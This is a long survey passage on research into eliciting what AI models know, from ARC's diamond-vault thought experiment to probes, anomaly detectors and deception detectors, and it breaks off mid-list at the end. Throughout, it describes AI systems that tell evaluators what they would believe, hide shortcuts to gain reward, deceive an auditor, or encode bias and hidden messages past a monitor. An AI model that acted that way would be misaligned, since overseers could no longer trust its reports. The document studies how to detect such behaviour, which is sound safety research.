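For half of the training range, honest answers earned more reward than flattering ones. At 0%, the model only had to continue a pattern it had already learned between 33% and 67%. This result is useful to developers whose evaluators are sometimes reliable, if they know when. The undetectable theft is a harder case because no evaluator, whatever its described quality, rewards the right answer.

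Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on text written from four slanted political points of view, two progressive and two conservative, and named the point of view in each prompt. They then asked the model for an unbiased point of view, which the training data did not contain. An AI grader found 64.8% of the paired answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training prompts did not name the point of view.

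But the original model, without fine-tuning, scored 82.0% when given the same request. So the slanted data made the model worse, and the descriptions undid a little under half of the damage. Harris and colleagues point out that the original model refused requests more often, and that its score doesn't show whether the method can overcome slanted data, because it had never seen any. They also treat the scores as only a rough guide, because a model closely related to the grader wrote the training text.

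Harris and colleagues discuss two objections to the method. The first is that developers may describe their evaluators wrongly, and the model may then learn from the wrong description. They accept this but think it is easier to describe the errors in feedback than to give feedback without errors. The second is that a model may treat the description as a clue to which real evaluators are judging it. If it is told that the evaluator is perfect, it might aim to satisfy the best evaluator it considers plausible. It would then still be a human simulator, but one that simulates a more capable human. The arithmetic test could not reveal this, because any careful person can add 4 and 5 correctly.

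### Separate marks for admitting a fault

A model may hide a fault because admitting it would lower its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt to remove this incentive. After finishing a task, the model writes a confession reporting whether it broke instructions or took an unintended shortcut. The confession receives its own grade.

According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, researchers trained GPT-5 with ordinary reinforcement learning on a range of tasks and used confession training a quarter of the time. In those cases the model still did the task, but the researchers trained it on its report about the task rather than on the task itself. The model could therefore earn reward for taking a shortcut in one part of training and for admitting shortcuts in another.

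A confession is a kind of reporter that answers questions about the model's own conduct instead of questions about a diamond. Grading it separately means the model loses less reward by reporting honestly, but the grader, human or not, still has to be able to recognise an honest report. If a shortcut is too subtle for the grader to notice, a confession that omits it can earn full marks, and so can a model that confesses only what the grader would catch. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept. It seems most useful where a grader can verify a fault once it knows where to look, because an honest confession then saves the work of finding it.

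### From known answers to questions nobody can check

All of these experiments need an answer key. Without one, nobody could have calculated the share of the gap that Burns and colleagues' student models recovered, or noticed that labels meant to track accuracy actually tracked political leaning. In some cases, the key also helped produce the result. Harris and colleagues used a test at 17% suggestibility, which lies outside the training range, to choose among saved versions of their arithmetic model. The owner of the vault could not run a comparable test on thefts that nobody can detect.

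Canavan and colleagues worry most about failures that go undetected because developers have no examples with known answers to test a method on. Developers would be in this position if they used an unsupervised method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice. A method that did well on school mathematics could then keep giving confident wrong answers until something went badly wrong.

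A student that outperforms its small supervisor may have learned to predict the people who wrote the answer key, since a simulator of those people would also score well. Burns and colleagues note that their models had probably seen many of the tasks in some form during pretraining, in text where people discussed the answers, and that knowledge no one has written down may be harder to elicit.

Tests are more informative when the answer key comes from a record rather than someone's judgement. Examples of such records are the bloggers' stated gender and what ARC's trusted operator knows about her own tampering. In both cases, the evaluators can be wrong while the researchers still know the truth. But these tests still involve facts that people can state and that somebody once knew.

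A failed test is stronger evidence about the unknown cases than a successful one. If a method follows a character's opinion instead of correct arithmetic, its developers have good reason not to trust its answer about the diamond. A success is stronger evidence when the test is closer to the real problem, which for the human simulator means using evaluators whose mistakes the model can easily predict. Burns and colleagues suggest supervising the strongest available models with labels from third-grade schoolchildren. A model trained on human writing should be able to imitate a child's mistakes, and adults could check whether it did.

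## Choosing a reporter by its internal computation

Correct labels can fit the direct translator and the human simulator equally well, but the two compute their answers differently. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a feature of the human simulator's computation that training could penalise without also penalising the direct translator.

They add a regulariser to the reporter's loss:

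total loss = answer loss + λ · R(reporter)

R is the penalty, and λ is its weight. With error-free labels, training favours the reporter with the smaller R. The task is then to find an R that is smaller for the direct translator however the predictor works.

A developer can count a reporter's parameters or time its computation without inspecting neurons or knowing what any part of the network represents. ARC began with penalties based on these measurements and only later asked what the predictor's parts do.

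### Small reporters and fast reporters

The most obvious R measures complexity, for example by summing the squares of the reporter's parameters. A human simulator has to contain the evaluator's whole picture of the world and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. A direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The translator's advantage should grow if developers train a separate reporter for a single question, such as which places contain diamonds, because the translator then needs very few definitions while the simulator still needs the whole picture.

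The counterexample is a very large predictor. The human simulator's size depends on how people think, which doesn't change as the predictor grows, but the translator's definitions may keep getting longer. For example, to report how many people are in a room, the translator needs a definition of a person. That definition is fairly short if the predictor represents solid bodies, longer if it represents molecules or atoms, and longer still if it represents fields.

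ARC's Game of Life example shows the same effect. The translator has to store the full pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its size grows in proportion to the pattern. The simulator stores rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly, so it is the simpler program when the objects are large enough. Christiano and colleagues concede that the example about people in a room is unrealistic and could not continue forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. But existing neural networks look complicated enough inside that translation could already be complex.

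A penalty on computation time is based on a similar intuition. The simulator has to do inference across the evaluator's whole net to answer even one question, while the translator can look the answer up. A large predictor can reverse this advantage too. If it has ten trillion nodes and most questions involve many of them, the lookup takes a lot of computation even when each node needs very little.

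The translator has one advantage that may last. It can reuse what the predictor has already inferred about what is happening, while a simulator that reasons as well as it can in human terms has to start from scratch. The counterexample therefore works only if the training questions never require very difficult inference. Hopeless inferences, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, could defeat the translator too, so they give it no advantage. ARC found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones. Someone might construct questions that take a simulator a long time but are quick for a reporter that reads what happened from the predictor, and ARC left this open for further research.

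### A robber who tampers before deciding whether to steal

The reporters can also be separated by when the predictor computes the information they need. The predictor first works out what will happen, and only then what the video will show. The human simulator needs the forecast of the video because it starts from what the evaluator will see, whereas the translator can read the diamond's position earlier. ARC therefore proposes to penalize a reporter for all the computation that goes into the values it reads. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, because otherwise a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which require almost no computation, and redo the later work itself.

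Suppose the predictor simulates events in the order they happen. A robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long after he leaves. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor reaches the theft. The simulator has to wait for the rip, because its answer depends on whether the evaluator will find out.

A more careful robber defeats the penalty. At one o'clock he tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he leaves no clue that a person could notice. At two o'clock he decides whether to steal the diamond, and he goes ahead only if nobody can detect the theft. The tampering therefore settles what the evaluator will believe an hour before the robber settles what happens to the diamond.

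The translator has to run the computation up to two o'clock. A bad reporter can stop at one o'clock and answer "yes" if it finds a good argument either that the diamond will be in the room or that the evaluator will believe it is. In a huge predictor, each further value takes a lot of computation, so looking for such arguments is worthwhile even if the chance of stopping early is small. If this rule ever saves time in training without changing an answer, training may select it.

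This reporter still has to recognise real diamonds in the predictor's terms, because one half of its rule depends on them. ARC reasoned that if the best reporter under some penalty always contained a direct translator along with a few shortcuts, people could try to separate the two. They might use imitative generalisation to search for a translator and shortcuts that an assisted person could use to do well in training. She could then ignore the shortcuts when she wanted true answers. ARC thought it less than 50% likely that it could improve the penalties enough for this to work.

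### A dictionary for one predictor

A direct translator is like a dictionary for one particular predictor. To tell whether a diamond is in the room, it might check whether the 38th node has the same value as the 187th, which would be meaningless in a predictor with different nodes. The human simulator reads only the nodes for the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those the same way. ARC suggests penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with, where "works" means roughly that its answers look plausible to a person.

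The justification is that a translator also carries information about the predictor. Suppose a full description of the predictor takes 100 units, the translator takes 30 and the simulator takes 10. Anyone who has the translator and knows how people think can infer part of the predictor. If that shortens the predictor's description by 25 units, the predictor and translator together take 105 units, compared with 110 for the predictor and simulator.

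A bad reporter can get round this by memorising what its predictor should look like. It spot-checks the predictor, behaves as a human simulator if the predictor matches, and gives nonsensical answers if not, so it works with only one predictor. The check takes little time, and the memorised description may be short even for an enormous predictor, such as a model of physics that applies the same few laws to every atom. A realistic predictor would also have to represent what is in the room at the start, including the people, and that takes a long description. ARC doubts that this makes the penalty work, because the simulator captures how people behave just as well as the translator does, but it considers the question open.

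### Stories that agree across many cases

A reporter's answers may each look plausible but seem suspicious when compared. Suppose tampering occurs in two nearly identical situations but leaves a visible sign in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that one, it may be telling people only what they could have noticed themselves.

Statistics can reveal less obvious patterns. In the earlier example of plans that repeatedly read one memory location, the human simulator gives about a 25% chance that the diamond is safe and about a 25% chance of tampering, but less than a 1% chance of both, because either one is enough to explain the picture. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be about 6%. The direct translator gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the diamond is safe, with no such link between them. A penalty on unexplained correlations like this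 one would favour the translator.

A bad reporter might learn to hide the correlation. It could start from the simulator's answers, find pairs of events that would look suspiciously linked, and adjust the answers. The right direction depends on whether the evaluator overestimates or underestimates how often the diamond will look safe. Finding this out seems to require many runs of the whole predictor, which would be slow. But the reporter could find many of the evaluator's errors using a model of intermediate size. If the evaluator's net has N nodes and the predictor's has a trillion times N, a model with 2N nodes would add almost no computation.

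ARC suspects that some way to cheat always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone could establish the truth. However, it calls its argument "very far from watertight". A reporter that does not know which other cases developers will compare must keep its answers consistent across a vast number of possible comparisons. Similarly, in the theory of computation, an examiner with little computing power can verify far more by questioning two witnesses who cannot confer than by questioning one, because neither witness knows what the examiner asked the other. Answering honestly might likewise take less computation than any other way of staying consistent.

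### What the prize contest added

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave another 24 proposals honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had listed. ARC then published new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

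Some entrants wanted to reward reporters for varied answers, because they expected only the translator to distinguish between situations with identical videos. But a bad reporter can vary its answers at random. Suppose that after watching a certain video, an evaluator would think there was a 10% chance of theft. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed, a number that determines apparently random choices, and answer "stolen" in one case out of ten. Its answers depend on the predictor's state and fit the video, but they don't depend on whether a theft actually happened.

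Random answers are of little use, so the largest group of prizewinners proposed to reward answers that help another AI, which might use them to guess the predictor's internal values, for example. A reporter could then encode information in its choice of words or, if developers prevent that, in claims that the evaluator cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC could not show that such a code would always be easy to compute once developers had added safeguards, so it counted the claim that it would be as an additional pessimistic assumption.

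Another prizewinner, Sam Marks, proposed that a reporter's answers should change gradually when the world does. In a series of thefts, a robber might raise a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until by the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The translator reports a theft every time, while the simulator reports the first nine and then says that the diamond is safe. Developers could penalise such jumps whenever the predictor's internal state has barely changed. But a small internal change may represent a large change in the world, as when a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences adds the word "not" to one of them.

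Other winners proposed training a series of increasingly capable predictors and adapting the reporter a little each time. Many machine learning researchers also hope that a model that starts out honest will need only small updates to stay honest. ARC replies that a predictor may acquire a fundamentally different way of predicting. For example, a model of the Game of Life that tracked single cells might begin to track moving objects as well. An honest reporter would then need a completely new way to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, and it might be easier to add a human simulator for the new part. The resulting reporter would tell the truth about some of the predictor's knowledge and answer as a person would about the rest.

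Like the later *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, one group of proposals marked each label with the strength of the evaluator who gave it. ARC objected that the model would probably learn how the labels were produced, and might then behave badly when the prompt specified an evaluator who could never have existed.

Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and none of the main families of approaches worked in the worst case. Some made the bad reporter's task harder, which could help developers who need a method that works for ordinary models, not every conceivable one.

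### Asking why a reporter is consistent

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. Either reporter's answers would usually fit this expectation, the translator's because it exposes something in the predictor that makes diamonds stay where they are, and the simulator's because it searches for a story that people would find consistent.

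A reason, in this sense, is a way to verify that a model will probably behave as expected. The crudest way is to run the whole model on many inputs and observe its behavior, but there may be a much shorter one. For example, if one neuron represents "diamond in the room at ten minutes", another represents "diamond in the room at eleven minutes", and a large weight connects them, then that weight explains most of the correlation between them.

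Developers could train for a reporter and a reason together, and favour short reasons, or reasons that depend on the predictor instead of the reporter. ARC also suggests a more principled test. Let H be the hypothesis that the reporter correctly matches the predictor's concepts to human ones. Developers would compare two probabilities:

P(finding this reason | H) / P(finding this reason | a random reporter)

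If H had a one-in-a-million chance of being true beforehand, the ratio would have to be well above a million to make H likely. A human simulator should score poorly because its search would produce consistent answers whether or not it had matched the concepts correctly. ARC admitted that the proposal was vague and that it could not yet define a "reason".

### The usual reason for a diamond on camera

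By November 2022 Christiano and Mark Xu had found a way to use explanations without training a reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with a set of cases in which the camera shows a diamond and nobody has tampered with anything. Developers find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases. When the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new case, they check whether the same explanation still applies.

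For example, π might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so the image stays the same from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same only because he chose an object that reflects light in the same way. Even a replica exact to the last atom would not fit π. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot move them, but the swap is a very large disturbance that the robber arranged to leave no trace.

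In general, let f(x) measure some property of the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts a diamond on camera. Over the trusted cases f varies around its mean, E[f]. For a new input x*, developers want to know how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in the trusted cases. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but this method looks for unusual processing. A model may handle a strange input in its normal way, or a familiar one in a new way. The owner does not have to understand π, and no part of the system has to translate the predictor's knowledge into her language.

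ARC did not expect to prove such explanations for large networks, so it turned to heuristic arguments, which give estimates that new considerations may overturn. In a heuristic argument, two quantities are treated as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, if two neurons are each active on 10% of inputs, the first estimate is that both are active at once on 1% of inputs. Once someone points out that a large weight connects them, the estimate rises.

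At the time, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) divided its work about equally between defining heuristic arguments, using them to detect anomalies, and finding explanations. It thought there was a good chance that finding explanations was impossible. ARC's later post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses a further difficulty, that two mechanisms might differ with no fast way to tell them apart.

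ARC also proposed an experiment in which a model predicts a 100-by-100 Game of Life grid with two sensors. Normally, when the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, has travelled from one to the other. The method should detect when two separate gliders produce the same timing. In another experiment, researchers train a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and try to detect inputs that activate it. Backdoors are useful for testing because researchers know which mechanism causes the change.

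One objection is that the theory may be true by definition. If a predictor counts as "knowing" that the diamond is gone only when the usual explanation fails, the method can never miss a case in which the predictor knows. The theory therefore needs a definition of explanation that does not depend on the desired verdict.

False alarms are a more practical worry. Suppose a robber brings a new kind of drill and the vault's AI stops him in a new way. The diamond is safe, but perhaps not for the usual reason, which could set off an alarm. A researcher who has since left ARC expected such alarms to be common, while colleagues thought it would take stranger events to cause them. ARC's proposed remedy relies on tampering being fragile. If an honest AI carries out only half of its plan, the robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will all show the same thing. Half-finished tampering can leave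 one camera showing a diamond and another an empty pedestal. The remedy fails if the robber attacks the cameras too, because half of an honest defence would also leave them showing different things.

ARC hoped that anomaly detection would also catch a scheming model when it stopped cooperating. The former ARC researcher doubted this too, because such a model serves the same aims when it behaves well in training and when it later acts against people, so in one sense the reason for its behavior never changes.

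In 2025, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reported tests of many detectors on models deliberately trained to behave oddly. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous behaviour very well on some tasks, but none worked well on every task. The paper suggests that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but need to improve before they are used for more serious purposes. They score features of the models' internal activity and do not use heuristic arguments, so the results are little evidence of whether ARC's theory could work. According to the former researcher, ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm for the general problem. The plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is to estimate the risk of catastrophic failure instead. As of 2026, mechanistic anomaly detection is still a research goal, and developers could not yet use it to protect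 a vault.

### Interpreters have to choose too

Looking inside the predictor to read off what it knows may be no simpler than training a reporter. In an easy case, a researcher finds one neuron that represents whether there is a diamond in the room and checks its value. Christiano and colleagues point out that training a reporter would also be easy in this case, with a penalty on using many neurons. Both methods might mistakenly pick a neuron for "a person would think there is a diamond" and would have to rule it out by looking at how it relates to other neurons.

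In the hard cases, a diamond corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internal values, perhaps one with a longer description than the predictor. Many functions of that size will fit whatever a researcher hopes to find, so she needs a way to choose among them. She might check whether her readings of different parts agree, or reject a reading that seems to build the concept from scratch instead of finding it in the network. If she could state these rules exactly, developers could use them as a regulariser to train a reporter. Otherwise, she has no assurance that her judgement will work on a stronger model. ARC therefore considers interpretability and its own approach extremely closely related. The main difference is that interpretability researchers usually study existing networks, while ARC wants a method that works for any network.

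This difficulty has a more general version in mathematical logic, where sentences are true or false under an interpretation, which assigns a meaning to each term. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in a standard formal language has an interpretation that makes them all true. So if a teacher's answers don't contradict one another, a reporter might find a way to read the predictor that makes every answer "true", even where the teacher is wrong. The word "diamond" could refer to whatever internal feature fits the labels. The reporter's answers would then be true under its own interpretation but still mislead the owner about the vault.

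Chance alone can produce a few such readings. If a predictor has a million independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be on or off, about one will match all 20 labels in a set of 20 by accident. With 100 labels, an accidental match is almost impossible. But adding labels does not rule out a feature that follows the teacher's reasoning, because it will match all her answers, including the wrong ones.

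One response is to have interpretability experts label what particular pieces of the predictor represent, and to train the reporter on those labels. The experts could follow each piece from the moment it appeared in training, when its meaning might be easier to recognise. This would favour a reporter that follows the predictor's structure over one that fits any convenient meaning to it. But the labels would still come from humans, and the reporter would learn to repeat any mistakes they made consistently.

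## Reading a model's knowledge from its activations

Since 2022, researchers have used linear probes, which are very small reporters, to try to find out what real language models know. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations hold whatever the model has computed about the text so far.

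A linear probe turns one of these lists into a probability, such as the probability that a statement is true. If φ(x) is the list of activations for a statement x, the probe computes

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

θ contains one weight for each activation, and θ · φ(x) is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights. The constant b is added to this sum, and σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. With activations 2, −1 and 0.5, weights 1, 0.5 and −1, and b = 0, the total is 1 and the probability is about 0.73.

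To train a probe, researchers run the model on labelled statements, save the activations, and use gradient descent to adjust θ and b until the probe's probabilities match the labels. The model stays the same. The weights θ define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far each statement's activations lie along it.

A penalty on size, one of the regularisers ARC considered, would favour a probe over almost any other reporter. A probe typically has a few thousand parameters, too few to encode how people think, so it cannot simulate an evaluator from scratch. But a model that learned to predict human writing may already compute what people would believe, and a probe could read that instead of the truth. If people label only the statements they judge correctly, a probe that reads human beliefs and one that reads the truth both fit the labels.

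### A search that uses no labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find the truth without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Collin Burns later led OpenAI's experiment with weak supervisors.

The method takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It then trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true. Call these p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. The loss for each question is the sum of two terms:

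- Consistency: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²
- Confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term penalises probabilities for the two versions that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 every time, so the confidence term rewards a low probability for one of the versions.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
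| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A probe that gives "cats are mammals" a probability of 0.9 and "cats are not mammals" 0.2 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.2 and 0.9. The search can find a direction, but someone still has to decide which end of it means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both choices and reported the better one, which requires knowing the correct answers. They also describe a way to decide that, in principle, needs no labels.

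The two versions of a question also differ in their last word, and a probe could simply detect that. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from the activations of each "Yes" version, and did the same for the "No" versions.

The tests of CCS covered ten sets of questions, on subjects such as the tone of film reviews and the right ending for a story. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after adjusting for their tendency to favour one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' own answers and the trained probe.

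Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to lead the models into answering wrongly. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the CCS probe was detecting something other than the answer the model was about to give. However, people could answer all these questions, so the truth was always the same as an informed person's opinion.

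### Burns's case against relying on evaluators

Like ARC, Burns expected human feedback to stop working once models made claims too complicated for people to assess. He disagreed more with approaches that rely heavily on human judgement, such as amplification and debate, than with ARC's work.

Burns avoided labels mainly because they make a method harder to test. Labels get worse as questions get harder, so a method that depends on them may work on today's models and fail on later ones. A method without labels does the same thing whether or not anyone can answer the question, so Burns thought its success on questions people can answer might be evidence about how it does on the rest. He also wanted to exploit useful regularities in real networks, such as their tendency to represent meaningful properties as directions in their activations, and did not hold himself to ARC's worst-case standard.

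He also saw that an advanced model would probably represent what a person would say, and that CCS might find this instead of the model's own belief. The experiments had not shown that CCS could tell the two apart. But he expected a model to have only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and choose among them. He suggested that on a question too hard for any person, the feature for human opinion should give a probability near 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should give one much closer to 0% or 100%. He estimated a chance of about 75–80% that advanced models would represent truth accessibly or that developers could easily make them do so.

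This way of choosing works when people know that they don't know the answer, but in the undetectable theft the evaluator is confident and wrong. One feature would read as a firm "yes" about the diamond and the other as a firm "no", and the owner still wouldn't know which to believe.

Another researcher replied that the absence of labels mattered less than Burns thought, because label-free methods work mainly when a model represents truth simply. If it does, an honest reporter is also much simpler than most dishonest ones, and training on labels with a penalty on complexity should find it. On this view, both approaches depend on how simply a model represents the truth once it knows things that people don't.

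### Every opinion passes the consistency test

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that the CCS loss cannot single out truth. A probe can track any property that divides questions into two groups, such as whether they contain an even number of letters, by setting p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for one group and the reverse for the other. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

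The same calculation applies to the vault after the undetectable theft. A probe on the predictor's knowledge might give "the diamond is there" a probability of 0.02 and "the diamond is not there" 0.98, while a probe on what the evaluator would believe might give 0.98 and 0.02. Both probes have a consistency loss of 0 and a confidence loss of 0.0004. This is the human simulator problem again, but the choice in training is between two directions in the activations instead of two reporters.

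The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that a linear probe can express all of them or that training finds them. Which probe training finds depends on inductive bias, as with ARC's two reporters, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see which features training found. In the first, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and in many runs the CCS probe identified the added word perfectly.

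In the next experiment, each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on reviews whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion, which the researchers chose at random. CCS and two other label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have represented her beliefs. Her opinion and the proposed answer used the same words, so a probe could get this result by checking whether they matched.

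A further experiment avoids that explanation. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always giving the wrong answer when the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not include her opinion of the last text. When that text was about a company, nearly half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer, although they differed from the others only in their random starting weights. The probes that made this error did well on other topics. They apparently followed a pattern of mistakes that the model had inferred, much as a human simulator would. The other label-free methods mostly still gave the right answer.

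Farquhar and colleagues also doubted that the consistency requirement contributed much to CCS's results, even in ordinary cases. CCS made similar predictions to a standard statistical method that ignores consistency and simply finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most.

They also disagreed with Burns about the number of truth-like features. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and these beliefs would all be about as consistent as the truth, so extra consistency rules would not remove them. A probe trained on correct labels did well in all the experiments, but nobody could supply those labels for a superhuman model.

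### Models that give Bob the wrong answer

Farquhar and colleagues put a misleading opinion into the prompt. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, instead trained models to give wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 question sets, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a fixed mistaken rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition set, for instance, Bob's labels treat a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high.

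The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. The correct answer and the answer the model is about to give both fit all of the training labels. The two differ when Bob is in the prompt, so the test shows which one each probe learned.

Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one. They then calculated how much of the gap it recovered between a probe trained on Bob's labels and one trained on the truth. The best method, a labelled probe that reads both versions of each question, recovered 89% of the gap when trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's, and 75% when Bob's questions were also harder than those in training. In that harder test, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the probe trained on Bob's labels and 0.87 for the one trained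 on the truth.

Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did almost as well on Alice's easy questions as a probe on any other layer. They could pick this layer without knowing anything about Bob's errors.

CCS did worse, recovering 54% of the gap when the researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions. It recovered only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, which is possible because CCS doesn't need labels. So not needing labels, Burns's main reason for using CCS, gave it no advantage here. But CCS probes rarely tracked the model's output instead of the truth. A probe that worked on Alice's questions usually worked on Bob's too, though many worked on neither.

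These results are encouraging because the labels covered only easy cases and the test covered cases where the model's answers were false. But Bob is an easy simulator to avoid. His mistakes follow simple rules, which the models learned late, usually through a small adjustment to their weights. When Mallen and colleagues let fine-tuning change all the weights, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. Language models learn human beliefs throughout pretraining, so those beliefs could be built in much more deeply than Bob's. The models had also learned the right answers from labels, so somebody already knew those answers.

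### A diamond in a Python list

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a small version of ARC's vault in code for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example is a short Python program in which a list representing the vault starts with a diamond in it. Code written for a protector and a robber then changes the list. Afterward, three measurements record how shiny the shiniest object in the vault is, how hard the hardest is, and whether a printed description of the vault mentions a diamond.

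All three can indicate a diamond when there isn't one. In one example, the protector's code replaces the functions that report shininess and print the description, so that they always return the results expected for a diamond. The robber then removes the diamond, and a rock that is just as hard remains.

The training set has 5,000 trusted programs, made from simple actions that never falsify the measurements, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive but the diamond is gone. The researchers gave the methods no true labels for the untrusted programs. They scored each method by the probability that it would rate a program where the diamond is present above one where all three measurements are faked.

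Roger and colleagues compared several methods. The simplest was ARC's baseline strategy, which trains only on trusted cases. Another trained a probe on programs whose measurements disagreed, since disagreement suggests that someone tried to tamper and failed, in the hope that the probe would also recognise successful tampering. A third removed the direction in the activations that best indicated whether all of the measurements would be positive, then trained a probe for the diamond on what remained. In the vault example, this corresponds to deleting the feature for what the evaluator will see, so that the probe has to use something else.

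Four methods beat the simple ones on the diamond programs. Roger and colleagues say in one place that these four came close to matching a probe trained on the true labels, and in another that they fell well short of it.

They also built three other datasets. One consists of stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may deceive its auditor instead. The probe for disagreeing measurements did best there but was far from perfect, and some simple methods rated faked successes above real ones. The same probe beat the simple methods on the dataset of altered texts. On the dataset of programs with test cases, no method helped much, partly because the models were poor at predicting the tests.

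These tests resemble the undetectable theft more closely than the questions Burns and colleagues used, because the evidence is wrong in the cases that matter. It is less clear what the models knew. As Mallen and colleagues point out, nobody had trained these models on the correct answers, so a failed probe might mean that the model didn't know the answer. In the stories, the "truth" about whether the AI had reached its target was GPT-4's judgement.

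### Detectors for deliberate deception

By 2025, researchers including Goldowsky-Dill et al. and Parrack et al. were using probes to detect when models mislead people on purpose. To evaluate such a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has enough of these examples.

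One difficulty is telling a strategy from a habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which then decided on the loans. The training data favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which conveyed the bias without incurring the penalty. The summaries alone don't show whether the model planned to conceal its reasons or only picked up a way of writing.

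Researchers often get deceptive answers by placing a model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying. The model may then only be playing a part, without trying to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes. If the model's answer contradicts something it said elsewhere, researchers may label the answer a lie even though the model now believes it.

Smith and colleagues suggest varying the scenario to see whether the model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its audience believes. A poker player stops bluffing when she thinks her opponent has seen her cards, but a stick insect looks like a twig no matter who is watching. They also consider several ways to get around the shortage of examples, such as fine-tuning models to deceive or taking labels from a model's written reasoning. They think these would help but not be enough.

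A human simulator is more like the stick insect, which misleads without strategy, so even a perfect detector of strategic deception might miss it. A detector for any statement the model believes is false would be more useful to the vault's owner. Smith and colleagues discuss this option and expect similar problems with it. Researchers must already know what the model believes to label the training examples, and ELK is supposed to provide that information.

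### Models that answer questions about activations

Researchers have to train a separate probe for each question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to read activations and answer any question about them in ordinary language. An activation oracle resembles ARC's reporter more closely than a probe does. It is also far larger than a probe, since it begins as a copy of the model it reads.

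The researchers write a prompt with a question and some placeholder tokens, such as question marks. They then add the activations they want to examine to the oracle's own activations at those positions, scaled to the same size. Training used about a million examples of three kinds:

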